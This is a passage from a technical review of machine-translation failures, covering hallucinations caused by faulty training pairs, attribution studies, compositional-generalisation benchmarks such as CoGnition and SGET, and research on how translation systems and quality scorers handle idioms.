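| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The wrong translation every time | "that is what she said." |

How the faulty pairs are arranged therefore affects the kind of failure. If one source has a thousand different targets, no single continuation is right, and the model tends to repeat itself. If a thousand sources share one target, the model learns to produce that target for almost any input. The results in the last two rows are less surprising than they look, because the training data included the 21 test sentences with wrong translations. The models in the two rows above had never trained on the test sentences.

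The football player example is about the closest anyone has come to testing Colbath's guess about the Bible, which was that a system without a good translation might output a piece of its training text. In this example, a system did so word for word. This shows that it can happen in a small model with 12 percent faulty data, but not that it happened at Google.

On the ordinary TED test set, the model without faulty pairs scored 33.65 BLEU and the other four scored between 33.26 and 34.03, so a developer tracking only this score would not have noticed the problem. The same patterns were weaker in the other direction, from English into German, where only three sentences produced hallucinations with the first kind of faulty pair and two with the second.

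Two common ways of making extra training data can pass hallucinations from one system to the next, because both train the second system on the first system's output. Distillation trains one network on another's translations, and back-translation makes new sentence pairs by translating ordinary text from the target language into the source language.

To count unrelated translations, the team used software that flagged a translation if it was among the 1 percent least similar in meaning to its source and also either contained suspicious repetition or was the translation of several different sources. The software flagged 41 pairs in the original TED data, 120 after a model trained on clean data retranslated it, and 688 after the model with 21 shared targets did. When that type of model back-translated a million English sentences, the software flagged 7,280. The count for the models prone to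 repetition was only three, but the method detects repeating text poorly, so that count may be too low.

Raunak and colleagues measured an increase in bad training pairs, but they did not train new systems on this data to see whether those systems hallucinated more. Distillation does not always increase hallucination. In the domain experiments, it barely changed the hallucination rate. In the multilingual tests of 2023, a small model distilled from the largest M2M model hallucinated less than its teacher on languages with little or moderate training data, perhaps because its training gave every language pair equal weight.

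### What happens inside the network

A natural guess is that the network stops using the source when it hallucinates. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested this by measuring how much each source token contributed to each output token. They used layerwise relevance propagation, which starts at an output token and passes credit for it back through the network, layer by layer. At every step t, the contributions R of the source tokens x and of the earlier output tokens y add up to 1:

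Σ Rₜ(xᵢ) + Σ Rₜ(yⱼ) = 1

The team altered English sentences by misspelling words, capitalising words at random or inserting a token at the start, and collected 2,200 cases in which the Chinese translation changed completely. For example, a few missing letters in a passage about Republicans Abroad produced a notice about the right to delete comments on a website.

The guess was wrong. The source's total share was slightly higher during hallucinations than in the normal translations, but it was distributed differently. During hallucinations, it fell mostly on a few tokens near the beginning of the sentence, even when the misspellings were elsewhere, and it barely changed from one output token to the next.

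In an invented example with three source tokens, a normal translation might have source contribution shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the first output word, then 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the second, as the network moves through the sentence. In a hallucination, the shares might be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for both words. Xu and colleagues compared such lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. The similarity between the two words' lists is about 0.26 in the normal translation and 1 in the hallucination.

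This refines the suggestion by Müller and colleagues that an unfamiliar source can have almost no effect on the output. The source still affects the output, but in much the same way at every step, so it can't guide the translation from one word to the next.

Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, found that in Romanian-English translation, contributions were somewhat more spread out over the source in hallucinations than in good translations. This and the apparently contradictory finding by Xu and colleagues could both be true, because the two studies measured spread differently. Tang and colleagues measured it for each output token separately, while Xu and colleagues averaged over the whole translation first. In the invented example, the hallucination has the more even shares at each step (its largest share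 is 0.6, against 0.8 for the normal translation). But if a third word drew mainly on the third source token, the normal translation would have the more even average.

### Altered sentences and naturally rare ones

People do not write sentences with a random token at the front. "She hirpled home" is also unusual, but it is grammatical and has a correct translation, so a system could be sensitive to random tokens and still handle sentences like this one well.

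The Romanian study offers some of the best evidence that the two are related. Translation quality was lowest for natural sentences containing at least one token outside the system's vocabulary. Tang and colleagues then took 200 sentences that the system translated well and inserted either an unknown token or the common Romanian word "e" in the same positions. The unknown token did far more damage, especially early in the sentence. So rarity mattered in both natural and altered sentences. But an Estonian-English system was much less affected in the same test. The Romanian system had noisier training data, which may be why rare words harmed its translations so much.

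The signs that Xu and colleagues found also helped detect hallucinations in natural text. They trained a small classifier only on altered sentences and tested it on unaltered TED talks and EU law. Given one hallucination and one other translation, it rated the hallucination as more suspicious about 97 percent of the time for English-Chinese and 91 percent for German-English. But it could miss hallucinations in which the system mistranslated a long stretch of rare or unseen words, which are the cases most like naturally rare phrasing.

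Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, are more sceptical of artificial tests. They trained a German-English system on standard competition data, had it translate 1.3 million clean sentences of the same kind, and asked professional translators to check 3,415 suspicious outputs. Only 294 were hallucinations. Methods from the artificial experiments did badly at finding them. A criterion from earlier domain-shift research, that the output shares almost nothing with the reference translation, flagged two of the 1.3 million sentences. They also searched for identical translations of different sources, which should be common if hallucinations are copies of training text, but this found only 7 of the 118 outputs that were fully detached from their source. Of 44 different outputs of that type, only four copied a training sentence exactly, although others contained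 long pieces that were frequent in the training data. The football player is therefore an extreme case, and natural hallucinations seem more often to be assembled from familiar pieces.

Natural hallucinations were unstable too, like the artificial ones. The team took 200 of the system's low-confidence translations, generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network, and used quality-estimation software to choose the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 percent, and the number of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. The source sentences were unchanged, so the system was capable of translating most of them correctly. Fully detached outputs were the hardest to repair.

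## Familiar words in combinations the system has not seen

New combinations of common words are the clearest test of whether a system has learned more than its training sentences, because an unknown word cannot explain the error. A system that mistranslates "She hirpled home" may not know the word "hirpled". But if a system translates "lazy lawyer" and "small dog" correctly and gets "lazy dog" wrong, it knows both words and has failed to combine them. *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2021) reports that in January 2021 a popular web translation engine translated "James breaks his promise" into Chinese correctly, but translated "Taylor breaks his promise" into Chinese that means "Taylor keeps his promise".

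### New phrases from 2,000 common words

Ordinary text is a poor basis for this test because a sentence can be hard for several reasons at once. Li and colleagues therefore built a simpler dataset, CoGnition. They took English sentences from a collection of short everyday stories and kept those with at most 20 words, all from the 2,000 most common. Professional translators corrected Chinese machine translations of these sentences, which gave 216,246 sentence pairs. The team trained a Transformer on 196,246 of the pairs and kept 10,000 for an ordinary test.

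For the main test, the team made 2,160 phrases, which they call compounds, out of words and short modifiers that occur in the training data. One compound is "saw the dirty car he liked". Fewer than 1 percent of the compounds themselves appeared in the training data. The team put each compound into five training sentences, replacing a phrase of the same type, which produced 10,800 test sentences. Translators then judged whether the system had translated the compound correctly, ignoring any mistakes in the rest of the sentence.

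The instance error rate is the share of the 10,800 sentences in which the system mistranslated the compound. The aggregate error rate is the share of the 2,160 compounds that the system mistranslated in at least one of their five sentences.

| Test sentences | BLEU | Instance error rate | Aggregate error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 69.58 | – | – |
| All new compounds | 48.66 | 27.31% | 61.62% |
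| Noun phrases ("the waiter") | 51.29 | 21.94% | 54.03% |
| Verb phrases ("liked the building") | 47.55 | 22.25% | 55.56% |
| Prepositional phrases ("about the bee") | 47.14 | 37.72% | 75.28% |

The system scored very well on the ordinary test. It scored 99.74 on the training sentences that supplied the contexts, so it could reproduce their translations almost word for word. Changing one phrase in them lowered the score to 48.66.

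The two error rates show how much the surrounding sentence matters. If only the compound mattered, the system would mistranslate each one in all five sentences or in none, and both rates would be 27 percent. If errors fell on sentences at random, the aggregate rate would be 1 − (1 − 0.2731)⁵, or about 80 percent. The actual aggregate rate, 62 percent, is between the two. When the system mistranslated a compound at least once, it did so in about two of the five sentences on average, so it could usually translate that compound in some contexts but not in others.

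One failed compound was "on the ball", in a sentence about someone who "became sick from eating all of the peanut butter on the ball". In the Chinese translation, the peanut butter was on the sports field. The rest was right, so the sentence still scored 61.4 BLEU. Many of the test sentences describe odd situations like this one, which may have made them harder.

The error rate rose with the length of the compound, from 4.5 percent for a determiner and a noun, such as "the waiter", to 36.6 percent for the longest compounds. The type of modifier also mattered. Adding an adjective raised the error rate by less than 3 percentage points, while adding a modifier after the noun, such as "he liked" in "the dog he liked", raised it by almost 20. Chinese puts this modifier before the noun, and the system often failed to move it. The frequency of the individual words made little difference, although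 all of them were fairly common. The system made fewer errors on compounds whose words had often occurred near each other in training.

*LexMatcher* (2024), a paper on choosing training data for translation, later tested the LLM Llama 2 on the same data. It reports an instance error rate of 68.6 percent when the model had only eight example translations in its prompt and 18.5 percent after further training on a sample of CoGnition, compared with 28.4 percent for the Transformer. The 68.6 percent figure may be too high. Li and colleagues released an automatic checker that accepts only the word translations in a fixed dictionary. If *LexMatcher* used it, correct translations that used other words would have counted as errors.

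### New structures

In CoGnition, the new phrases mostly fit into familiar kinds of sentence. *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (Kumon, Matsuoka and Yanaka, 2024) also tested sentence structures that were new to the system. Its dataset, SGET, pairs English sentences generated from a grammar with Japanese translations produced by fixed rules. Each sentence has only one accepted translation, so the researchers could count exact matches. They trained a Transformer from scratch on 43,800 sentences and fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same sentences.

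| What is new in the test sentence | In training | In the test | Transformer | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary test) | – | – | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| The combination of words | "The goat ate the apple." | "The dog found the goat." | 58.2% | 87.0% |
| The combination and a word's form | "The boy offered the girl the game." | "The boy offers the girl the game." | 40.5% | 72.7% |
| The structure | "The kid broke the cup on the table." | "The baby in the room cried." | 45.2% | 79.4% |

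In the last example, phrases like "on the table" attach to the object of the verb in the training sentences but to the subject in the test. Kumon and colleagues conclude that new structures are harder than new combinations of words. That is true on average, but both systems did worst when they also had to produce a new form of a verb.

Accuracy also varied widely between structures. The Transformer was right 68.4 percent of the time when the subject had an adjective attached, 11.9 percent when it had a prepositional phrase, and 1.2 percent when it had a relative clause such as "that Emily liked". Llama 2 scored 96.5, 93.6 and 75.9 percent respectively. Japanese, like English, puts adjectives before the noun, but it also puts prepositional phrases and relative clauses there, so a system has to move them. Translating "the dog he liked" into Chinese poses the same difficulty. "The dentist our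 goalkeeper's landlord recommended has retired" also has a relative clause in its subject, so it is riskier to translate than its everyday vocabulary suggests.

Nesting gave a similar result. The training sentences had one, two or four levels of nested clauses, as in "Mary knows that John knows that Emma cooks". The Transformer was right on 79.8 percent of sentences with three levels but on only 6.2 percent of those with five or six. Llama 2 scored 97.4 percent on three levels and 82.0 percent on five or six. But the Transformer translated strings of five or six adjectives almost perfectly after training on at most four, again without reordering anything. Sentence length alone does not explain the failures, because the team had added long training sentences made by joining shorter ones. Without those sentences, Llama 2's accuracy on five or six levels fell from 82.0 to 59.2 percent.

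Kumon and colleagues also checked whether strange content affected the score. They had replaced many nouns to avoid sentences like one where somebody eats a bed. When they trained and tested Llama 2 without those replacements, its score on the new combinations and structures barely changed, from 80.6 to 79.1 percent. So the odd content in CoGnition may not matter much, at least for an LLM.

It is unclear how much of Llama 2's advantage is real generalisation. Relative clauses attached to subjects were new to the Transformer, but Llama 2's original training text very probably contained them, in both English and Japanese.

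### Changing one part and disturbing the rest

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021) argue in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language* that good translation is only partly compositional. In arithmetic, which is strictly compositional, 3 + 5 is 8 in any formula that contains it, but the translation of a phrase can depend on the words around it. In "She hated bananas and she liked dates", a translator needs the first half to know that the dates are fruit. Idioms are a more extreme exception, since their meaning does not come from their words. But when nothing in the context affects a phrase, its translation should stay the same.

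The team tested this on English-Dutch Transformers trained on about 1 million, 9 million or 69 million sentence pairs. They joined two sentences with "and", changed only the first, and checked whether the translation of the second stayed identical. The table gives the share of cases in which it did.

| Second sentence | Change to the first sentence | 1 million pairs | 9 million pairs | 69 million pairs |
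|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, generated | One noun | 81% | 90% | 92% |
| Simple, generated | Replaced completely | 53% | 76% | 82% |
| From real text | One noun | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| From real text | Replaced completely | 25% | 39% | 47% |

Even with the most training data, replacing the first sentence changed the translation of a real second sentence more than half the time. Not every change was an error. The team examined 900 altered pairs by hand, from this test and others. In tests like this one, 40 percent of the differences involved an error in one of the two translations, and 38 percent were rephrasings that were equally good or bad. Most of the others reflected a real ambiguity in the source. With more training data, systems made fewer errors and rephrased more.

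Another test replaced a word with a synonym or a different spelling, such as "doughnut" with "donut". The translation should stay the same, but the system trained on the most data gave identical translations for only 63 percent of real sentences. Most of the differences were in other parts of the sentence. In one case, a sentence about a king eating a doughnut sometimes became one about a king eating a donkey in Dutch. The team found no sign that a change in spelling led to a suitable change in style, such as from British to American usage. Dankers and colleagues conclude that the systems can use both local and wider context but often use the wrong one. For instance, the systems translated some idioms too literally, which is the opposite mistake from letting one word change the rest of the sentence.

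Zheng and Lapata (2021), in *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization*, offer one explanation for why a change in one place affects another. They trained a small network on invented sequences in which one relation linked a middle item to the item on its left and another linked it to the item on its right, roughly like "cat in house with garden". There were ten relations on each side. In training, all ten left-hand relations occurred in short sequences of their own, but only one of them occurred together with a right-hand relation. The test used the other nine.

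When the network only had to identify the right-hand relation, it was always correct. When it had to learn both relations, its accuracy on the right-hand one fell to about 55 percent. The middle item's representation had to carry information about both relations, and a new value on the left disturbed the information about the right. Accuracy rose to 97 percent when the input included a marker showing which relation to identify. So the network could learn the right-hand relation in a form that carried over to new combinations, but ordinary training on both relations did not produce that form.

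In translation, nobody can mark the relevant words in advance, so Zheng and Lapata had the encoder process the source again before each new piece of the translation, to focus on what was relevant to that piece. This improved results on CoGnition and two other datasets, but it multiplies the encoder's computation by roughly the length of the translation.

*Compositional Translation* (2025) describes a translation method for languages with little training data. It keeps some of the advantages of working phrase by phrase. An LLM splits a sentence into shorter phrases and translates each one. It then translates the whole sentence using those phrase translations as examples, so the final step still has the full context.

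### Translating from a written grammar

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial LLM can be sure that a combination of words is new to the model. Petty, Goe and Linzen avoided this problem in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) by inventing pairs of languages. They put the complete grammar and word list in the prompt, with no example translations, and asked the model to translate one sentence.

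The grammars consist of paired rules. One half of each rule builds a phrase in the first language, and the other half builds the matching phrase in the second. A sample grammar includes these:

- A sentence is a subject followed by a verb phrase in language A, and a verb phrase followed by a subject in language B.
- A verb phrase is a verb followed by an object in A, and an object followed by a verb in B.
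- The names "sirlob" and "livhuj" in A are "zatpuj" and "vacfaq" in B, and the verb "rofxew" is "tuvrol".

To translate "sirlob rofxew livhuj", the model has to recognise "sirlob" as the subject and "livhuj" as the object. The second rule gives the verb phrase "vacfaq tuvrol", and the first rule puts the subject after it to form "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj". A simple computer program could do this without error for a grammar of any size, but the two OpenAI models below could not.

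| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| 117 | 97.9% | 94.6% |
| 837 | 91.2% | 57.5% |
| 4,037 | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| 8,037 | 48.7% | 1.3% |

Accuracy also fell as sentences got longer. Averaged over all grammar sizes, GPT-5 was right on 95.0 percent of sentences of about five words, 75.3 percent of those of about 20 words, and 73.4 percent of the longest, which averaged about 36 words. The exact levels are uncertain, since GPT-5 scored only 21 percent in a second experiment with the same word orders and about 8,000 rules. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

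The decline with grammar size probably reflects difficulty finding words more than difficulty combining them. The sample grammar needs only a few dozen rules for sentence structure, so most of the rules in a grammar of 8,000 must be word pairs. GPT-5's most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target language, leaving a source word untranslated and omitting a word, which fits this explanation. Reordering words caused little trouble, unlike in the experiments with smaller systems. Sentence length is closer to a test of combination, and the decline with length was more gradual.

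Accuracy was much lower when verbs took endings that depended on the subject. Even with the smallest grammars, GPT-5's accuracy fell from almost 100 percent to between 40 and 45 percent. Kumon and colleagues also found new verb forms difficult. But part of GPT-5's drop may come from the test itself. When translating from a language with these endings into one without them, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had exactly the same accuracy at each of the four smallest grammar sizes, which would be unlikely if the models' mistakes were the only cause.

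Petty and colleagues recount a 2024 finding by Aycock and colleagues that LLMs translating a language with very little written text relied mostly on the example sentences in its grammar book and gained little from the explanations. GPT-5's near-perfect scores with small grammars show that a newer model can translate from rules alone. But familiarity still mattered, since GPT-5 got no sentences right when the target language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks, an uncommon kind of text, although the grammar was no harder.

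### A construction learned without its examples

Petty and colleagues supplied rules and no examples, whereas Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, supplied examples of English but removed those of one construction. The construction, as in "a beautiful five days", uses "a" with a plural noun, which English normally does not allow. The researchers detected 2,448 examples of it in a corpus of about 100 million words, in about 0.02 percent of the sentences and other utterances. They trained some small language models on the full corpus and others on the corpus without these examples.

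These models do not translate. The test was whether they gave a higher score to the correct phrase than to each of four damaged versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". For a phrase C of n tokens, the score was

score(C) = (1/n) × log( P(C | preceding words) / P₀(C) )

P is the model's probability for the phrase, and P₀ is the probability based only on how common its words are. Dividing by P₀ keeps a phrase from getting a high score just because it contains common words. A model that guessed would beat all four versions 6.25 percent of the time.

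Models trained on the full corpus were right 70 percent of the time, and those trained without the construction were right 47 percent. Simple models that count runs of two or four words scored zero, even when trained on the full corpus. The researchers could not be certain they had removed every example, so they tested whether a few missed ones could explain the result. They added 300 phrases in a scrambled order to the training text, and the models hardly got better at that order.

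The models seem to have learned the construction from related ones. Phrases like "a few days" also combine "a" with a plural noun, and sentences like "Five miles is a long way to go" treat a plural amount as a single thing. When the researchers removed these as well, the models gave new examples of "a beautiful five days" clearly lower scores. Removing an even larger amount of unrelated text had less effect.

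These experiments suggest that networks learn patterns that extend beyond their examples, but that their reliability depends on how much related material they have learned from. Misra and Mahowald's models learned a construction missing from their training text, which they could not have done by only storing phrases. GPT-5 did worse as Petty and colleagues made their grammars and sentences longer, so it was not applying rules reliably. The comparison is indirect, since GPT-5 got its rules in a prompt and the smaller models had to find theirs in the training text. Misra and Mahowald also tested only whether models recognise the correct form, which is easier than translating it.

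If this description is right, more varied examples should help, and there is some evidence that they do. Misra and Mahowald split the examples of the construction into two halves, one with a wider range of words, and models trained on that half generally gave higher scores to new examples. In translation, *LexMatcher* compared two sets of about 70,000 sentence pairs from CoGnition, one chosen at random and one chosen with a dictionary to cover words more evenly. With the more even set, Llama 2's instance error rate on new compounds fell from 18.5 to 15.6 percent, and its aggregate rate, the share of compounds that failed in at least one sentence, fell from 43.9 to 37.3 percent.

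## Idioms and other phrases whose meaning is not literal

In the experiments on new combinations, a system succeeded if it put familiar parts together correctly. Doing the same with an idiom gives the wrong answer. "Kick the bucket" means "die", which a translator can't work out from the words "kick" and "bucket". Compositional generalisation therefore doesn't help, and the system must have learned the whole phrase. It also has to recognise when the same words are meant literally, as in "When I kicked the bucket, it fell over".

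The German sentence "Es ist mir wurst, wenn du nicht kommst" shows how a translation can go wrong. The first four words literally mean "it is sausage to me", and a German speaker uses them to express indifference. Zaitova, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *It's Not a Walk in the Park!*, use the phrase to illustrate their grades for translations of idioms. Applied to the whole sentence, the grades look like this:

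| Grade | Translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | "It is sausage to me if you don't come." | Every word is right and the meaning is lost |
| Partially correct | "It matters to me if you don't come." | The topic is right but the meaning is reversed |
| Correct, as a paraphrase | "It doesn't matter to me if you don't come." | The meaning is right and the tone is flatter |
| Correct, with an English idiom | "I couldn't care less if you don't come." | Both meaning and tone are right |

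A translation counts as partially correct if more than half of the sentence is right, even when it means the opposite of the source. A literal translation of the idiom looks worse, but a reader would notice the error because the word "sausage" would be out of place.

### How older networks handled idioms

Early Transformers mostly translated idioms word for word. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, had NMT systems translate about 37,000 English sentences into seven European languages. Each sentence contained a phrase that can be an idiom, and annotators had already marked whether it was used figuratively or literally. A program searched the output for a literal translation of one of the idiom's key words, usually a noun. If it found one, it classed the translation as word for word, and otherwise as a paraphrase.

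The systems translated 76 to 82 percent of the figurative phrases word for word, depending on the language, compared with 91 to 95 percent of the literal ones. The range for figurative phrases is a rough estimate of the error rate, because some idioms exist word for word in a neighbouring language, where a literal translation can be right, and because the program did not check whether the paraphrases were correct.

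Dankers, Lucas and Titov also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much a Transformer draws on each word when it processes another. When the network paraphrased an idiom, the idiom's words drew more on each other and less on the rest of the sentence, as if the phrase were a single word. The decoder drew less on the idiom's noun and more on the marker for the end of the source sentence, which carries little information. They infer that the decoder produced the paraphrase largely from memory, much as a language model would.

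To test for a causal link, they trained classifiers to predict from the encoder's numbers whether the network would paraphrase an idiom. When they removed the information the classifiers relied on, an average of 27 to 40 percent of the paraphrases became literal. For example, the Danish translation of a phrase about something absent "across the board" in Britain now referred to a board of directors. But removing information about how common the idiom's words were had almost the same effect, making 27 to 34 percent literal. The experiment therefore shows that idiomatic translations are easy to disrupt, but it is weaker evidence about which information the network needs for them.

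In *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, Dankers and colleagues followed 20 idioms through the training of their English-Dutch systems. The systems first produced only common Dutch words, then translated the idioms literally, and only later learned the real translations. Systems with less training data were more likely to still translate idioms literally at the end of training. When the researchers surrounded the idioms with random words, nearly all the translations were literal.

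### Chinese idioms in nine systems

LLMs do better, but they still often mistranslate idioms. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) introduced IdiomEval, a scheme for classifying errors in idiom translation. Many Chinese idioms come from ancient literature. One that literally means "tomorrow's yellow flower" describes something outdated. Nine systems each translated 100 sentences into English, 25 from each of four domains (news, the web, Wikipedia and social media). Three native Chinese speakers judged each of the 900 translations, and about half (452) contained an error in the idiom.

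| Error | Number | System's wording | Correct wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated | 128 | "bring them problems" | "bring yourself problems" |
| Partly translated | 105 | "there is no place to stay" | "if you don't stay here, there is a place to stay elsewhere" |
| Literal | 90 | "I have no merits in this life" | "I live in poverty" |
| Left out | 74 | "the snake" | "the unwelcome snake" |
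| Other, including unnatural wording | 55 | "a glaring victory" | "a remarkable victory" |

Only a fifth of the errors were literal translations, so a search for odd images such as the sausage would miss most of them. The literal translation "I have no merits in this life" would also be hard to spot, because it makes sense.

GPT-4 did best, with errors in 28 percent of its translations. More than 80 percent of its translations of news were good, compared with only about 50 percent for web text and 60 percent for social media. These differences are imprecise because each domain had only 25 sentences. The overall error rate is probably higher than it would be in everyday text, because Yang and colleagues drew equally from common and rare idioms, including some that never occurred in their sample of older text. Newer models have since superseded the LLMs in this test.

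The team also measured how well automatic scores correlated with the human ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. For whole translations, COMET had the highest correlation, at 0.39. Quality-estimation software reached only 0.09 to 0.15.

### Scoring software that prefers the literal version

*The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, October 2026) identifies one reason for such poor scores. The researchers collected 163 English sentences with idioms and paired each with a literal and an idiomatic translation. For "He got cold feet right before the wedding", the literal Spanish translation means that the groom's feet were physically cold, while the idiomatic one means that he backed out. The translations covered nine languages. The researchers also joined sentences into longer passages, for a total of 10,963 items.

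They tested 21 systems, 11 of them dedicated quality-estimation models and 10 of them LLMs with instructions to give a score from 0 to 100. For each system and language, they calculated

preference ratio = mean score of literal translations / mean score of idiomatic translations

A system that gives literal translations an average of 66 and idiomatic ones an average of 60 has a ratio of 1.1. Any value above 1 means that the system prefers the wrong version. (For the MetricX family, where a higher score means more errors, the researchers turned the fraction upside down.)

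| System | Lowest and highest ratio | Languages in which it preferred the literal version |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-22 | 1.07 to 1.45 | 9 of 9 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.91 to 2.30 | 8 of 9 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.68 to 1.13 | 2 of 9 |
| MetricX-23 Large | 1.30 to 2.29 | 9 of 9 |
| MetricX-24 Large | 0.98 to 1.51 | 7 of 9 |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 0.37 to 0.77 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemma-4-31B, an LLM, with reasoning | 0.28 to 0.49 | 0 of 9 |

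Larger and newer systems generally did better, which makes sense if recognising an idiom depends on having memorised it. Of the 21 systems, only Gemma-4-31B and the two larger MetricX-24 models preferred the correct version in every language.

A second test used passages of three sentences, of which none, one, two or all three were literal. The ideal system ranks these four versions from most idiomatic to most literal. Marmonier and colleagues measured how closely each system matched this order with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of versions. Without ties, it equals the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Four versions make six pairs, so a system that gets one pair wrong scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Gemma-4-31B averaged between 0.72 and 1.00, depending on the language. MetricX-24 XXL ranged from 0.36 to 0.96,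 and CometKiwi-22's scores were negative for all nine languages.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of items, because all the longer passages reuse the same 163 sentences. Seven of the nine languages have only 15 sentences each, so results for individual languages are uncertain. The study also left out commercial LLMs. Still, the bias appeared in many systems and languages. Developers use quality estimation to choose among candidate translations and to filter training data, so a biased scorer could make a translation system more literal.

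### Verbs that change meaning in combination

Idioms are the extreme case of a wider problem. Liu, Ghosh and Jiang (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation*, compared three kinds of English verb phrase:

- In a verbal idiom, such as "spill the beans", the words give little clue to the meaning.
- In a verb-particle construction, such as "give up", a small word changes the verb's meaning, often in a way that is only partly predictable.
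- In a light-verb construction, such as "take a walk", the noun carries most of the meaning.

Eight systems translated sentences with and without verbal idioms, verb-particle constructions and light-verb constructions into seven languages. Quality-estimation scores fell most for verbal idioms and least for light-verb constructions. Because sentences with these expressions might be harder for other reasons, the analysis also accounted for sentence length, the number of senses per word and grammatical complexity. Across 305,428 translations, sentences with one of the expressions still scored about 0.08 lower on xCOMET, which runs from 0 to 1. Human ratings from eight years of WMT competitions were also lower for such sentences, though less consistently, and the expressions reduced the quality of human translations less than that of machine translations.

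The researchers later had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Google Translate translate 100 sentences of each kind and 100 ordinary ones into Czech, German, Russian and Chinese. The table shows how much worse each kind scored on average than the ordinary sentences, first on xCOMET and then on MetricX-24, which runs from 0 to 25. A negative number means the sentences with the expression scored better.

| Expression | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | Google Translate |
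|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal idiom | 0.10 / 0.74 | 0.11 / 0.42 | 0.13 / 0.92 |
| Verb-particle construction | 0.01 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.68 |
| Light-verb construction | 0.01 / 0.31 | 0.00 / −0.15 | 0.02 / 0.24 |

For GPT-5.1, almost all of the remaining loss is in verbal idioms, but some of that loss may come from the scorer. Liu and colleagues used the XL version of xCOMET, which favored literal translations in eight of the nine languages that Marmonier and colleagues tested, so it may have scored good translations by GPT-5.1 too low. This could explain part of the loss in Russian. It is a less likely explanation for the loss of 0.14 in Chinese, because Chinese was the one language in which the scorer slightly favored idiomatic translations. Marmonier and colleagues did not test Czech or German.

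The errors range from awkward to serious. In one sentence, a system translated "breaking up", in the romantic sense, with a Spanish verb for breaking. In another, "He's dead to the world", meaning he is fast asleep, became a Chinese statement that he had died. Both GPT models now have successors. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, covers GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and Claude Fable 5, from June.

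### Speech and text

Zaitova and colleagues compared systems that translate speech directly with systems that translate text. They selected 250 sentences whose idioms needed a non-literal translation and 250 news sentences, for both German and Russian into English, and used computer-generated voices for the speech. The table gives COMET scores.

| System | Input | German news | German idioms | Russian news | Russian idioms |
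|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Speech | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| SeamlessM4T | Speech | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| SeamlessM4T | Text | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| NLLB | Text | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3, an LLM | Text | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The speech systems scored lowest on idioms, which the paper emphasises, but SeamlessM4T's score fell about as much from German news to German idioms with text input (0.21) as with speech (0.22). The difference between DeepSeek-V3, which lost 0.13, and the dedicated translation systems was larger. Speech input need not be a serious obstacle either. When Whisper only transcribed the German idioms and DeepSeek-V3 translated the transcript, the score was 0.76, almost the same as for written text.

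### Why translations stay literal

One likely cause is that training data contains few examples of each idiom but many of its individual words. The order in which the English-Dutch systems learned and the results for languages with less text online both fit this explanation. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti et al., 2026), annotators marked 43 literal translations in a sample of 100 outputs from GPT-4.1. A much smaller model, with 590 million parameters, had only 18 literal translations but 59 hallucinations. It may have translated literally less often because doing so requires understanding the individual words.

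In *G-IdiomAlign*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to match an idiom with its equivalent in another language. The three wrong options were a literal translation, an idiom that shared a word with it and an idiom with the opposite meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly about 65 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from about 54 to 63 percent when it reasoned before answering. A preference for the literal option was a major source of error, especially in languages with less data. Perfect scores may not be possible because the team matched the idioms automatically, and LLM judges considered only about 69 percent of the sampled pairs outside Chinese-English fully equivalent.

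Failure to recognize an idiom's meaning can't explain every mistranslation. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the meaning of an idiom from four options, without context. GPT-5.2 chose correctly for 98 percent of idioms in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and for 84 percent in 12 languages and dialects with less data. Choosing a meaning from a list is easier than translating, but the result suggests that a strong model can often recognize the meaning of idioms that it might still translate badly.

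A second proposed cause is fine-tuning, the further training that prepares an LLM for tasks such as translation. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers overly literal wording in general, not only idioms. For the study, professional translators examined 500 translations from a widely used fine-tuning collection. In 40 percent of the English-Chinese examples and 34 percent of the German-English ones, more than a fifth of the text was too literal or otherwise unnatural. Models may therefore learn to stay close to the source's wording when they translate.

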